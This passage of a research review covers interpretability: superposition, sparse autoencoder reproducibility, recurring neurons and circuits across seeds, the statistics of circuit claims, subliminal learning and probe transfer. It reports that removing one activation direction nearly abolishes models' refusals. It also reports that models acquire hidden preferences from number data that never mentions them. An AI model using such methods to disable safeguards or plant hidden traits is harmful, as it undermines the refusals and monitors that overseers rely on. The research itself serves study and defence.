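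For a network that squares its weighted sums instead of applying ReLU, they could calculate the best allocation exactly. It depends on each feature's importance and on the kurtosis k, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. If k is above 3, there is a threshold λ such that

- features with an importance above λ get a dimension of their own,
- features between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ share dimensions,
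- features below 2λ/(k − 1) get nothing.

A feature that is zero 95% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1 has k = 20, so sharing extends down to about a tenth of λ. If k is 3 or less, no features share. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of exactly 3, so superposition occurs in this model only when features are more sporadic than normally distributed ones.

The theory predicts how much capacity each feature gets, but many weight matrices give the same capacities. It also shows that architecture affects how features share dimensions. In the squaring network, all the features that share dimensions form one large, loosely organised group, whereas features in the ReLU networks of Elhage and colleagues formed small shapes such as pairs, triangles and pentagons.

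### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to give every feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on how this happens. The random starting weights can leave two features closest to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there for the rest of training.

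A simplified calculation shows that such accidents should be common. If 20 features each settle on one of 100 neurons at random, the chance that at least two of them share a neuron is about 87%. The seed determines which features share a neuron, so two runs with the same architecture and data would usually have different mixtures.

Polysemantic neurons can also appear without any overlap between features. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons, rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back restores one feature per neuron. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the features' directions and by whether some readout can recover the features' values, not by the number of polysemantic neurons.

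Later theoretical results describe how the layer width needed for this recovery grows with the number of features active at once, k (no longer kurtosis). A single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost as k². Searching for the smallest set of features consistent with the activity needs a width that grows only as k, apart from a logarithmic factor. Both results assume a suitable set of directions, but do not show that training will find one.

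They also assume that the reader knows the directions. Someone inspecting a real network doesn't, and Shi and colleagues stress that finding the directions is a separate problem from reading values along them. Several sets of directions may reproduce the same activity almost equally well.

### Sparse autoencoders

The most common tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activity h of a model that has already finished training:

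z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

rebuilt activity = W₂z + b₂

loss = ‖h − rebuilt activity‖² + α × (sum of the entries of z)

The list z is much longer than h, and the last term pushes most of z's entries to zero. A popular variant, TopK, instead keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each entry of z has its own direction, a column of W₂, and the set of these directions is called a dictionary. Researchers interpret an entry by looking at the text that makes it active.

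If the dictionary were simply a list of the features the model uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the autoencoder's seed. The order of the entries is arbitrary, so they first paired entries across the two dictionaries to make the paired directions as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching the directions in W₁ and matching those in W₂ gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases (an angle of about 46° or less).

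The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features for one layer of Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of 32,768 entries, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries. Across nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of features appeared in only one dictionary. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single autoencoder therefore misses features that a researcher would have recognised.

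The model was the same throughout, so none of this disagreement reflects a difference in what it had learned. Much of the disagreement depends on the autoencoder's design. Overlap increased with longer training, was higher for autoencoders with the penalty on z than for TopK ones, and was lower for larger dictionaries.

Paulo and Belrose conclude from the disagreement between dictionaries that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, but that there is no universal list of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such a list exists and that a dictionary recovers its most common features first, so dictionaries may still disagree about the rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had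 a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text also shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for a standard method that doesn't look for sparse features. Rarity cannot fully explain the disagreement, though, because Paulo and Belrose found many unshared features that were active more often than the shared ones.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never.

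The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. The unstable features also had something in common across seeds, since a classifier that learned to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different autoencoders often divide up the same region of activity along different axes. If so, an inspector could reproduce a finding about the region but not about a single feature within it.

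### Whether two models share features

Autoencoder dictionaries from two models can differ because the models differ or because the autoencoders do. Suppose the two dictionaries share 40% of their features. This would suggest a large difference between the models if two autoencoders trained on the same model shared 95%, but almost none if they shared only 42%. Comparing models therefore requires a baseline from a single model, measured with the same dictionary size and matching rule.

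Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 131,072 features from two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. The models have different numbers of dimensions, so the researchers could not compare directions and instead checked whether features were active on the same texts. About 11,000 features (8% of the dictionary) matched at a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) at 0.5. Thousands of shared features, on subjects as narrow as mechanical bearings and trade tariffs, are good evidence that the models have a lot in common. The percentages are low, but this is weak evidence that the models differ, because large dictionaries match poorly even when they are trained on the same model.

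Networks can also resemble each other in ways that are hard to see from their dictionaries. *PhysSAE* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to networks that solve equations from physics. Autoencoders trained on the same network from different seeds found quite different directions, with an average similarity of about 0.35 after matching. But networks trained from different seeds had similar scores on a measure of how localised the causal effects were.

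Comparing the raw activity does not avoid the problem. Two networks may represent exactly the same features but arrange them differently, like the two pentagons. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of several standard similarity measures, which found that such a pair can score lower than two networks that share only some of their features. (Whether individual neurons and circuits recur across models is a separate body of evidence.)

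### Training weights to be readable

Superposition makes some weights harder to read than others, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train more readable ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), they trained small transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. They then chose simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed every part of the network that the task did not need and measured the remaining circuit.

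The circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in standard dense transformers with a similar loss on ordinary text. Many of the circuits' parts corresponded to recognisable concepts, and the parts had few connections between them. This is direct evidence that some transformers are easier to inspect than others.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and easier to read but the predictions worse. Larger models offered a better trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability.

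The factor of 16 comes from comparing networks with architectures that differ in size, because a sparse model has to be larger than a dense one to reach the same loss. Comparing models of the same size is a stricter test of whether architecture determines readability. In that comparison, the circuits also shrank as the weights became sparser, but the models became less capable too, so part of the difference could come from simpler computations.

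Sparser connections do not always reduce performance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Kong and colleagues (2026), who split neurons into more sparsely connected ones without increasing the number of non-zero weights. On small logic tasks, the neurons became less polysemantic and accuracy improved.

Another approach leaves the model as it is and looks for better units than neurons and attention heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into a sum of simple pieces:

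W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads from one direction, v, and writes to another, u. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The researchers trained the pieces so that only a few matter for any given input. They then used an adversarial procedure to try to spoil the output by removing combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces.

Many of the resulting pieces had recognisable roles, and those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. Inspecting the model one head at a time would have revealed only fragments of these computations. How readable weights are therefore depends partly on how they are inspected, although this evidence comes from a model that is tiny by current standards.

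### Objections to the superposition account

The toy networks show that superposition can occur, but they are less informative about large models. Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves and made them rare, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a language model. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". According to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each of three sources: crowding, rotated directions and accidents of training.

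Some apparent meanings may not be features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people looked for a common theme in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT. They found a theme in 80% of cases, compared with 82% for random directions and 14% for random sets of sentences. A neuron that seems to have three unrelated meanings may therefore reflect how similar sentences cluster in the model's activity, rather than three features that the model uses.

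Later experiments have also weakened the evidence that networks compute with more features than they have neurons. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, and it did better than a network that computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the setup had accidentally mixed the inputs together in the target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found shared neurons without such mixing, but only after they changed the loss. Superposition in computation therefore seems possible, but it depends on the training objective more than early results suggested.

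Another objection is that features may not be single directions. GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle, and a sparse autoencoder may cover such a shape with many local features, none of which describes the whole. Comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions, as is usually done, would then be misleading. But the evidence does not clearly favour either view, because compressing twelve correlated features that each have a single direction can produce a similar circle.

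The failures of sparse autoencoders are weaker evidence against superposition than they may appear. In one language model, an autoencoder had a feature for words that begin with S, but it did not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for that word activated in its place. Shi and colleagues show that the sparsity penalty can produce this behaviour even when a model has only two features, with perpendicular directions. The gap comes from the autoencoder's training objective, so it would appear whether or not the model stored its features in superposition.

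## Neurons and circuits compared across models of different seed or size

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model don't all find the same features, so many researchers who compare models match neurons and attention heads directly. Two models may run the same algorithm in different places or with different numbers of parts, or they may run different algorithms. If only the location differs, researchers can search for the same parts in the second model, but a different algorithm needs a new analysis.

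### Matching units in image networks

In a 2015 study, Li and colleagues ran four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same images to find out which units the networks shared. They correlated every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another, then paired the units in two ways. The loose method matched each unit with its most correlated partner, even if several units had the same one, while the strict method allowed each unit only one partner.

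In the first layer, the best loose pairs had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. All five convolutional layers contained some near-perfect pairs and some units without a good counterpart. On average, units matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

Matching units one-to-one often gave much worse pairs than letting several units share a partner. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same purpose. If one network has six units for faces and another has five, one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit. They also found groups of units that covered the same set of directions in different networks, although the individual units did not correspond. A unit without a good match is therefore weak evidence that the other network lacks the feature.

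### The few neurons that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, made a similar comparison for language models. They used five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, trained from different seeds. For each size, they correlated every MLP neuron in one version with every MLP neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens of text. With so many candidates, some pairs will match fairly well by chance, so the researchers subtracted a baseline:

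excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture of neurons)

If a neuron's correlation with its best partners averages 0.8 and its correlation with the best random mixtures averages 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, although they acknowledge that no cutoff is principled.

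Only about 1.3% of the neurons in a GPT-2 medium model (1,253 of 98,304) were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a close match in one of the other models usually had one in all of them, and matching neurons tended to be at similar depths.

Most universal neurons had a recognisable role. Some responded to a particular word, a comma in the previous token, a plural or a topic such as medicine. Eighteen of the 26 letters each had a neuron that responded mainly to that letter. Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected if each represents a single rare feature. The activity of other neurons was closer to a normal distribution, as expected if each mixes many features. Superposition could therefore explain much of why so few neurons were universal, since two models may have the same features but mix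 them differently in their neurons.

The models' general organisation was much more consistent than their individual neurons. From about the middle of GPT-2 medium, a growing number of neurons raise the probability of a related group of tokens, such as years. In the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of such groups become more common. Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern in all five seeds of GPT-2 medium and largely the same one in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights. Someone inspecting a new model could use this pattern to decide which layers to search, but would still have to find the individual neurons.

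### Attention heads that move between seeds

Attention heads with the same function appear in many models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a short phase early in training when induction heads form and transformers become better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture in a way that affected when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced this ability. The evidence that the heads cause it is weaker for large models.

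*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of a transformer with two layers of eight heads, trained with different starting weights and data order. The seed changed which heads became induction heads, but the models' overall organisation was similar. To see this, the researchers disturbed each head's weights and measured how the loss on individual tokens varied with the overall loss. When they plotted the results, the same kinds of token, such as word endings and numbers, appeared in similar parts of the plot for all four models. However, they judged the similarity largely by eye, and the models had only three million weights.

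Trott tracked the heads that attend to the preceding token, which form one half of the induction circuit, across seeds of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In larger models, these heads appeared earlier, developed faster and eventually attended more strongly to that token. He measured only where the heads attended, not what they did with the information.

A more specialised kind of head helps a model work out which meaning of a word applies, for example whether "lamb" means the meat (as in "marinated lamb") or the animal (as in "friendly lamb"). Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. In all nine seeds of Pythia 14M that they compared, this attention grew most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of training. The head that did this most strongly was in layer 3 in about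 half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

In the main version of Pythia 14M, disabling two such heads made the model worse at separating word meanings than disabling two other heads in the same layer. Rivière and Trott did not repeat this test on the nine seeds, so their evidence for those seeds comes from attention alone. They suggest that models with the same architecture may reach the same ability by different mechanisms. But finding a head that does the same job one layer later shows a difference in location more clearly than a difference in algorithm.

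### A circuit for choosing between two names

To say whether a whole algorithm recurs, researchers have to trace how heads work together. They have done this most thoroughly for indirect-object identification, the task that Sun and Toneva used ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary" in roughly three steps:

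1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it into the prediction.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the same steps in the larger GPT-2 medium. They used path patching, which replaces an attention head's output with its output on a different sentence and measures the effect along a chosen route through the network. All the types of head from GPT-2 small were also active in GPT-2 medium.

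One type of head, the negative mover head, behaved differently in the two models. Negative mover heads lower the score of whatever they attend to. In GPT-2 small they attend to all the names, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. GPT-2 medium has one such head in its circuit, which attends only to the second "John" and lowers its score. This head had the largest direct effect of any head on the choice between the names.

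Merullo and colleagues also gave GPT-2 medium a task in which it had to name the colour of one of several objects. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same as for the name task, but the model relied on heads that steer the mover heads towards the right object instead of inhibition heads that steer them away from the wrong name. Its accuracy was only 49.6%. When they adjusted four heads to make inhibition work as it does in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The parts of the circuit are therefore not specific to sentences about names, which may be one reason similar parts form in different models.

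Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the name circuit through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. They first worked out the fully trained Pythia 160M's algorithm, which also has three steps. Then they measured how much of each step's effect passed through the expected heads. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly determine the answer. These shares stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed.

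Individual heads changed function during training. One head in Pythia 160M became a mover head after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. As heads lost a function, others took it over, and the model's performance hardly changed.

Larger models used circuits with more components. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit of attention heads and MLPs that kept at least 80% of a model's performance. Across four simple tasks, the correlation between model size and the average number of components ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. Larger models' circuits also tended to change less during training.

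This is good evidence that models can use the same algorithm even when its location and the model's size change, but the test was biased towards finding that algorithm. The researchers looked for steps they had already identified in one model, so another procedure working alongside those steps could account for some of the remaining effect. All the models came from one family, and the tasks were easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, would show less consistency.

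### Counting the units and heads that carry the answer

He and colleagues measured the smallest number of parts that can change a network's answer. They used interchange interventions, the test that Méloux and colleagues applied to XOR networks.

The researchers began with 30 recurrent networks of the same design, each with six hidden units. The task was to compute the parity of a six-digit sequence, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. Suppose a network reads 1, 0, 0, which has odd parity. The researchers replace the activity of some units with their activity after 1, 1, 0, which has even parity. The network then reads the remaining digits, 0, 1, 0. Without the replacement, it should answer even. If the replaced units carry the parity, it answers odd instead.

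He and colleagues tested every set of units on all 512 combinations of three-digit sequences. They defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that produces the intended answer more than 90% of the time. All 30 networks had perfect accuracy, but circuit size was two in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one.

They then applied the method to the name task in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same size from Stanford's Mistral project, which differ from one another only in seed. These appear to be the same five small models in which Gurnee and colleagues looked for universal neurons. The two sentences in each test differed only in which name occurred twice, so one should be completed with "Mary" and the other with "John". At the final token, the researchers replaced some heads' outputs with the same heads' outputs on the other sentence. The intervention succeeded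 if the model then preferred the other name.

The researchers tested all 144 heads and all 10,296 pairs of heads in each model on 2,048 pairs of sentences. For larger sets, they tried every combination of the 14 most influential heads. The percentages in the table show how often the best set of each size changed the answer.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed for over 90% | Heads needed for over 95% |
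|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

All six models chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time, so their accuracy did not reveal these differences. Replacing the best two heads would change the answer almost always in the model with seed 81, but less than half the time in GPT-2 small.

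The contrast between GPT-2 small and the other models is not purely an effect of the seed, because the Mistral project used its own training recipe and a slightly different attention calculation, which scales down attention scores more in later layers. Only the comparison among the five seeds isolates the seed's effect. All five models needed two heads at the 90% threshold. At 95%, three models still needed two heads and the other two needed three.

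In all five seeds, the model's best pair of heads had one in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, counting layers from 0. A head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so these circuits were more alike than their head numbers make them appear.

### How much evidence a claim about mechanism needs

He and colleagues also worked out how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a network's internals. Suppose the claim is that replacing a certain pair of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time. The claim would be false if the true rate were exactly 90%, so the experiment has to rule that out. The information distance is the average evidence that each trial provides against the closest possibility that would make the claim false:

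information distance = μ·ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ)·ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

Here μ is the true success rate and τ is the threshold. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for an experiment with two outcomes. If the researchers accept a probability α of asserting a false claim, they need on average at least

number of trials = ln(1/α) / information distance

For seed 81, the success rate μ is 97.5% and the threshold τ is 90%. With α = 5%, showing that μ exceeds τ takes at least about 69 trials, and the researchers' procedure typically took 391. The best three heads in GPT-2 small succeed 90.5% of the time, which is much closer to the threshold, so the minimum rises to about 20,000 trials, and the procedure took about 94,000. Near the threshold, halving the gap between μ and τ roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

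The general definition covers several kinds of experiment. The information distance measures how well the best mix of these experiments can distinguish the real mechanism from the hardest alternative to rule out, among all those that would make the claim false. If both mechanisms would produce the same results, the distance is zero and no number of trials can establish the claim.

This is why behaviour sometimes provides no evidence about mechanism. The information distance between He and colleagues' recurrent network and its matched one-way chain is zero as long as the experiment only sets the input and reads the output at the chosen delay. The researchers prove that every recurrent network of the kind they studied has such a one-way counterpart, whatever delay is chosen.

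Small samples are also a problem when studying a model's internals. Researchers commonly test many possible circuits on a batch of prompts and report the best result. He et al. checked how often this practice would lead to accepting a claim that was false by half a percentage point. This happened 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. A small difference in reported circuit size between two seeds could therefore be due to sampling error.

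The figures in the table are exact for the 2,048 sentence pairs, but a new sample would give slightly different ones. Chance alone would typically move a success rate of 90.5% by about 0.65 percentage points. The success rates for GPT-2 small and seed 343 are close enough to 90% that a new sample could increase their circuit sizes by one.

### Seven instruction-tuned models

He and colleagues then audited seven models trained to follow instructions. The models came from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite 3.1 families and had 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. Besides the name task, some models had to recall the capitals of countries and answer multiple-choice questions, making 16 combinations of model and task.

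For each combination, the researchers searched for small sets of heads that could change the answer. Before the final test, they wrote down their claims, such as "at most three heads are enough", and predicted how many trials each would take. They established 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials per claim. For 89% of these claims, the number of trials fell within the predicted range.

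It is much harder to show that no smaller set would be enough, because every smaller set has to fail. Ruling out all pairs of heads in one model took between 110,000 and 330,000 trials. The researchers could establish the exact circuit size for only six of the 16 combinations.

Three of those six results concern recalling capitals, which the Qwen2.5 models did almost perfectly. The model with 1.5 billion weights needed exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 billion and 3 billion needed three. By this measure, circuit size does not simply grow with model size. This does not contradict Tigges and colleagues, because they counted all the heads and MLPs needed to perform a task, while He and colleagues counted only the heads needed to switch the answer at the final token.

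A further audit found that refusals depended on a direction in the residual stream in each of the five models that refused most harmful requests. These models refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests before the researchers removed that direction and at most 1.4% afterwards. Adding a direction of this kind made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The models therefore share a simple form of control, although each has its own direction. The audit did not trace how the models recognise harmful requests, which they could do in different ways.

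### Whether a different circuit size means a different algorithm

A circuit's size can change while the algorithm probably stays the same. He and colleagues followed the model with seed 21 through the second half of its training, from step 200,000 to step 400,000. Its best pair of heads succeeded 95.8% of the time at first, between 93.7% and 94.4% at the next three checkpoints, and 96.3% at the end. With a 95% threshold, the circuit size went from two heads to three and back to two. A small change in how well one pair of heads worked was enough to change the count, and nothing suggests that the model abandoned its algorithm and later returned to it.

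The recurrent networks also look more alike than their circuit sizes suggest. In all 30, replacing the values of a few units halfway through a sequence changed the stored parity of the earlier digits, and the network went on to use the new parity correctly. They all kept and updated a summary of the digits so far, but stored it in different numbers of units. The test doesn't establish that they used exactly the same procedure, because a network could pass by storing either the number of 1s or only whether that number was odd or even.

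In GPT-2 small, the best three of the counted heads are all inhibition heads from the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues traced. For the five seeds, He and colleagues do not identify what the heads do. These models may divide the same inhibition step among fewer heads, or use a somewhat different step. The test also covers only the final token, so it would miss a difference in how the models detect the repeated name earlier in the sentence.

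### Candidates for different algorithms

None of these studies clearly shows two language models with the same architecture using different algorithms for the same task. The clear cases with traced circuits come from much smaller networks, such as the transformers that Gibson and colleagues trained on different numbers of Markov chains. In language models, direct evidence shows that heads with the same function appear in different positions when the seed changes, but mostly in models with up to a few hundred million weights. The evidence that an algorithm can gain parts as models grow extends to models with 2.8 billion weights, for simple tasks in one model family.

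The strongest candidates for different algorithms involve models from different families or of different sizes. Sun and Toneva's Congruity scores separated GPT-2 from Pythia on the name task. In GPT-2 small, heads that lower the scores of names already mentioned work against the right answer, while Tigges and colleagues found that similar heads in Pythia help by lowering the wrong name's score. But GPT-2 medium also has a helpful head of this kind, so the difference does not fully separate the families. Both families have inhibition heads and mover heads, so they share an algorithm if it is described as three broad steps.

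The word-sense heads are another candidate. When Rivière and Trott changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in Pythia 14M attended mostly to "of", as if its rule were to attend to the previous word. The other still attended to "friendly", but neither reliably attended to the clue when it was a verb or noun instead of an adjective. Pythia 410M had heads that could attend to the clue in all these cases. Disabling its main heads did only about one-thirtieth as much damage as in Pythia 14M, perhaps because other heads did similar work.

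The larger model may therefore use a more general method, not just more copies of the same heads. But it also explained 52% of the variance in human judgements of word meaning, compared with 15% for the smaller model, so the two models may differ in how much of the task they have learned as well as in how they do it.

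## What an inspector can reuse on a second model of the same architecture

In the comparisons of GPT-2 and Pythia models, similar attention heads often appeared in different places. An inspector can therefore reuse the method on a second model of the same architecture more easily than the results from the first.

The method carries over almost completely. The inspector can run the same scripts on both models and keep the same prompts, interventions and order of work. But the results refer to particular directions, heads or values in one set of weights. They include feature labels, probes, circuit maps, steering directions (which researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour) and the thresholds at which a monitor raises an alarm.

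How much an inspector can reuse depends largely on the models' history. Developers usually make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, so the chat model starts from the base model's weights. Two models trained separately from different random weights may share only their architecture. Experiments on subliminal learning show how much shared starting weights can matter.

### A preference passed on through numbers

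In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that one language model can acquire another's preferences from data that never mention them. They called this subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the main experiment in four steps:

1. Instruct a language model to love a certain animal. (Cloud and colleagues chose owls.) This model is the teacher.
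2. Have the teacher generate sequences of numbers, and discard any output that refers to the animal.
3. Fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining outputs.
4. Ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Training on a teacher model's numbers can have a large effect on a model's preferences. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a preference for cats in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. The model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before fine-tuning, 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, and 2.9% after training on numbers from a teacher with no such preference.

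Cloud and colleagues did not get this transfer between models that came from different starting weights. They also proved a theorem that suggests why. Suppose that teacher and student have the same starting weights, and that training has changed the teacher's by a small amount d. For a given input, let J be the list of slopes of the network's output with respect to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J·d. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the square of this gap, its weights change by

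student's step = η · Jᵀ(J·d)

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · (student's step) = η · (J·d)²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever input it trains on. If that change, d, came from one step of gradient descent on some loss, such as a measure of how little the model favours owls, then to a first approximation the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

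For example, in a network with two weights, a teacher's change of (1, 2) and slopes of (3, −1) give an output gap of 3 − 2 = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.3, −0.1). The second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the overlap between the two changes is still positive, at 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

The argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher did. Its gradients are then different, and the gap between the two networks' outputs reflects every difference between them, not just the teacher's new preference.

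Li and colleagues tested the effect of starting weights within a single architecture, a small classifier of handwritten digits with some extra outputs that played no part in classifying digits. They trained a teacher on digits, then trained a student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student was never trained on digits or labels, yet it classified 75.16% of digits correctly when it began with the same starting weights as the teacher. With different starting weights, it classified 9.52% correctly, about what guessing would give.

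The theorem covers only one small step, while real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports a similar digit experiment tracked over 100 seeds. The student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit classification 78% of the time. The average agreement was tiny (cosine similarity 0.0075), but it accumulated. When the researchers removed the helpful part of each step, average accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

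### How far shared starting weights matter in language models

The result is less clear-cut in language models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small Pythia and OLMo models, varying the starting weights and the pretraining data separately. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. For those students, they also measured how far the probability of naming the animal exceeded a matching control's.

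| Teacher and student share | Pythia: students above all controls | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: students above all controls | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

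(For Pythia, the data differed only in their order. For OLMo, the models had different collections of text.)

Transfer was much stronger when teacher and student came from the same fully trained model, but it still occurred when they did not. In the OLMo models, sharing starting weights helped no more than sharing data. Tang and colleagues also tried a version in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The preference then passed between different models, with no consistent advantage for pairs from the same one. Common starting weights are therefore not strictly necessary, although early results had suggested they were. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required long fine-tuning that damaged the student's general language ability.

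Blank and colleagues explain these experiments using directions in a model's activity, which inspectors also use. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity in one direction, and fine-tuning on the numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Resetting the student's activity along that direction to its original value removed more than half of the preference. If another model represents cats in a different direction, the same numbers would not push it towards cats. In line with this, steering a Qwen model with its own directions made its numbers easier to predict, while steering OLMo with OLMo's directions made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict.

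Even if one model learned nothing unwanted from a dataset, a developer cannot assume that the dataset is harmless for another model of the same architecture. The models' history matters, and developers' records of it may be wrong. Tang and colleagues had to train replacements for a set of published Pythia variants after discovering that the variants, supposedly trained from different starting weights, had not used different seeds for those weights.

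### Tools moved from a base model to its descendants

Probes transfer well within a family of fine-tuned models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Each base model had two successors with the same architecture: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base on a stronger model's output.

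The training prompts came in similar pairs, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so that alarming words alone did not reveal which prompt was harmful. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to the successors and compared the AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the original kind of prompt and between −0.015 and +0.053 on an independent set.

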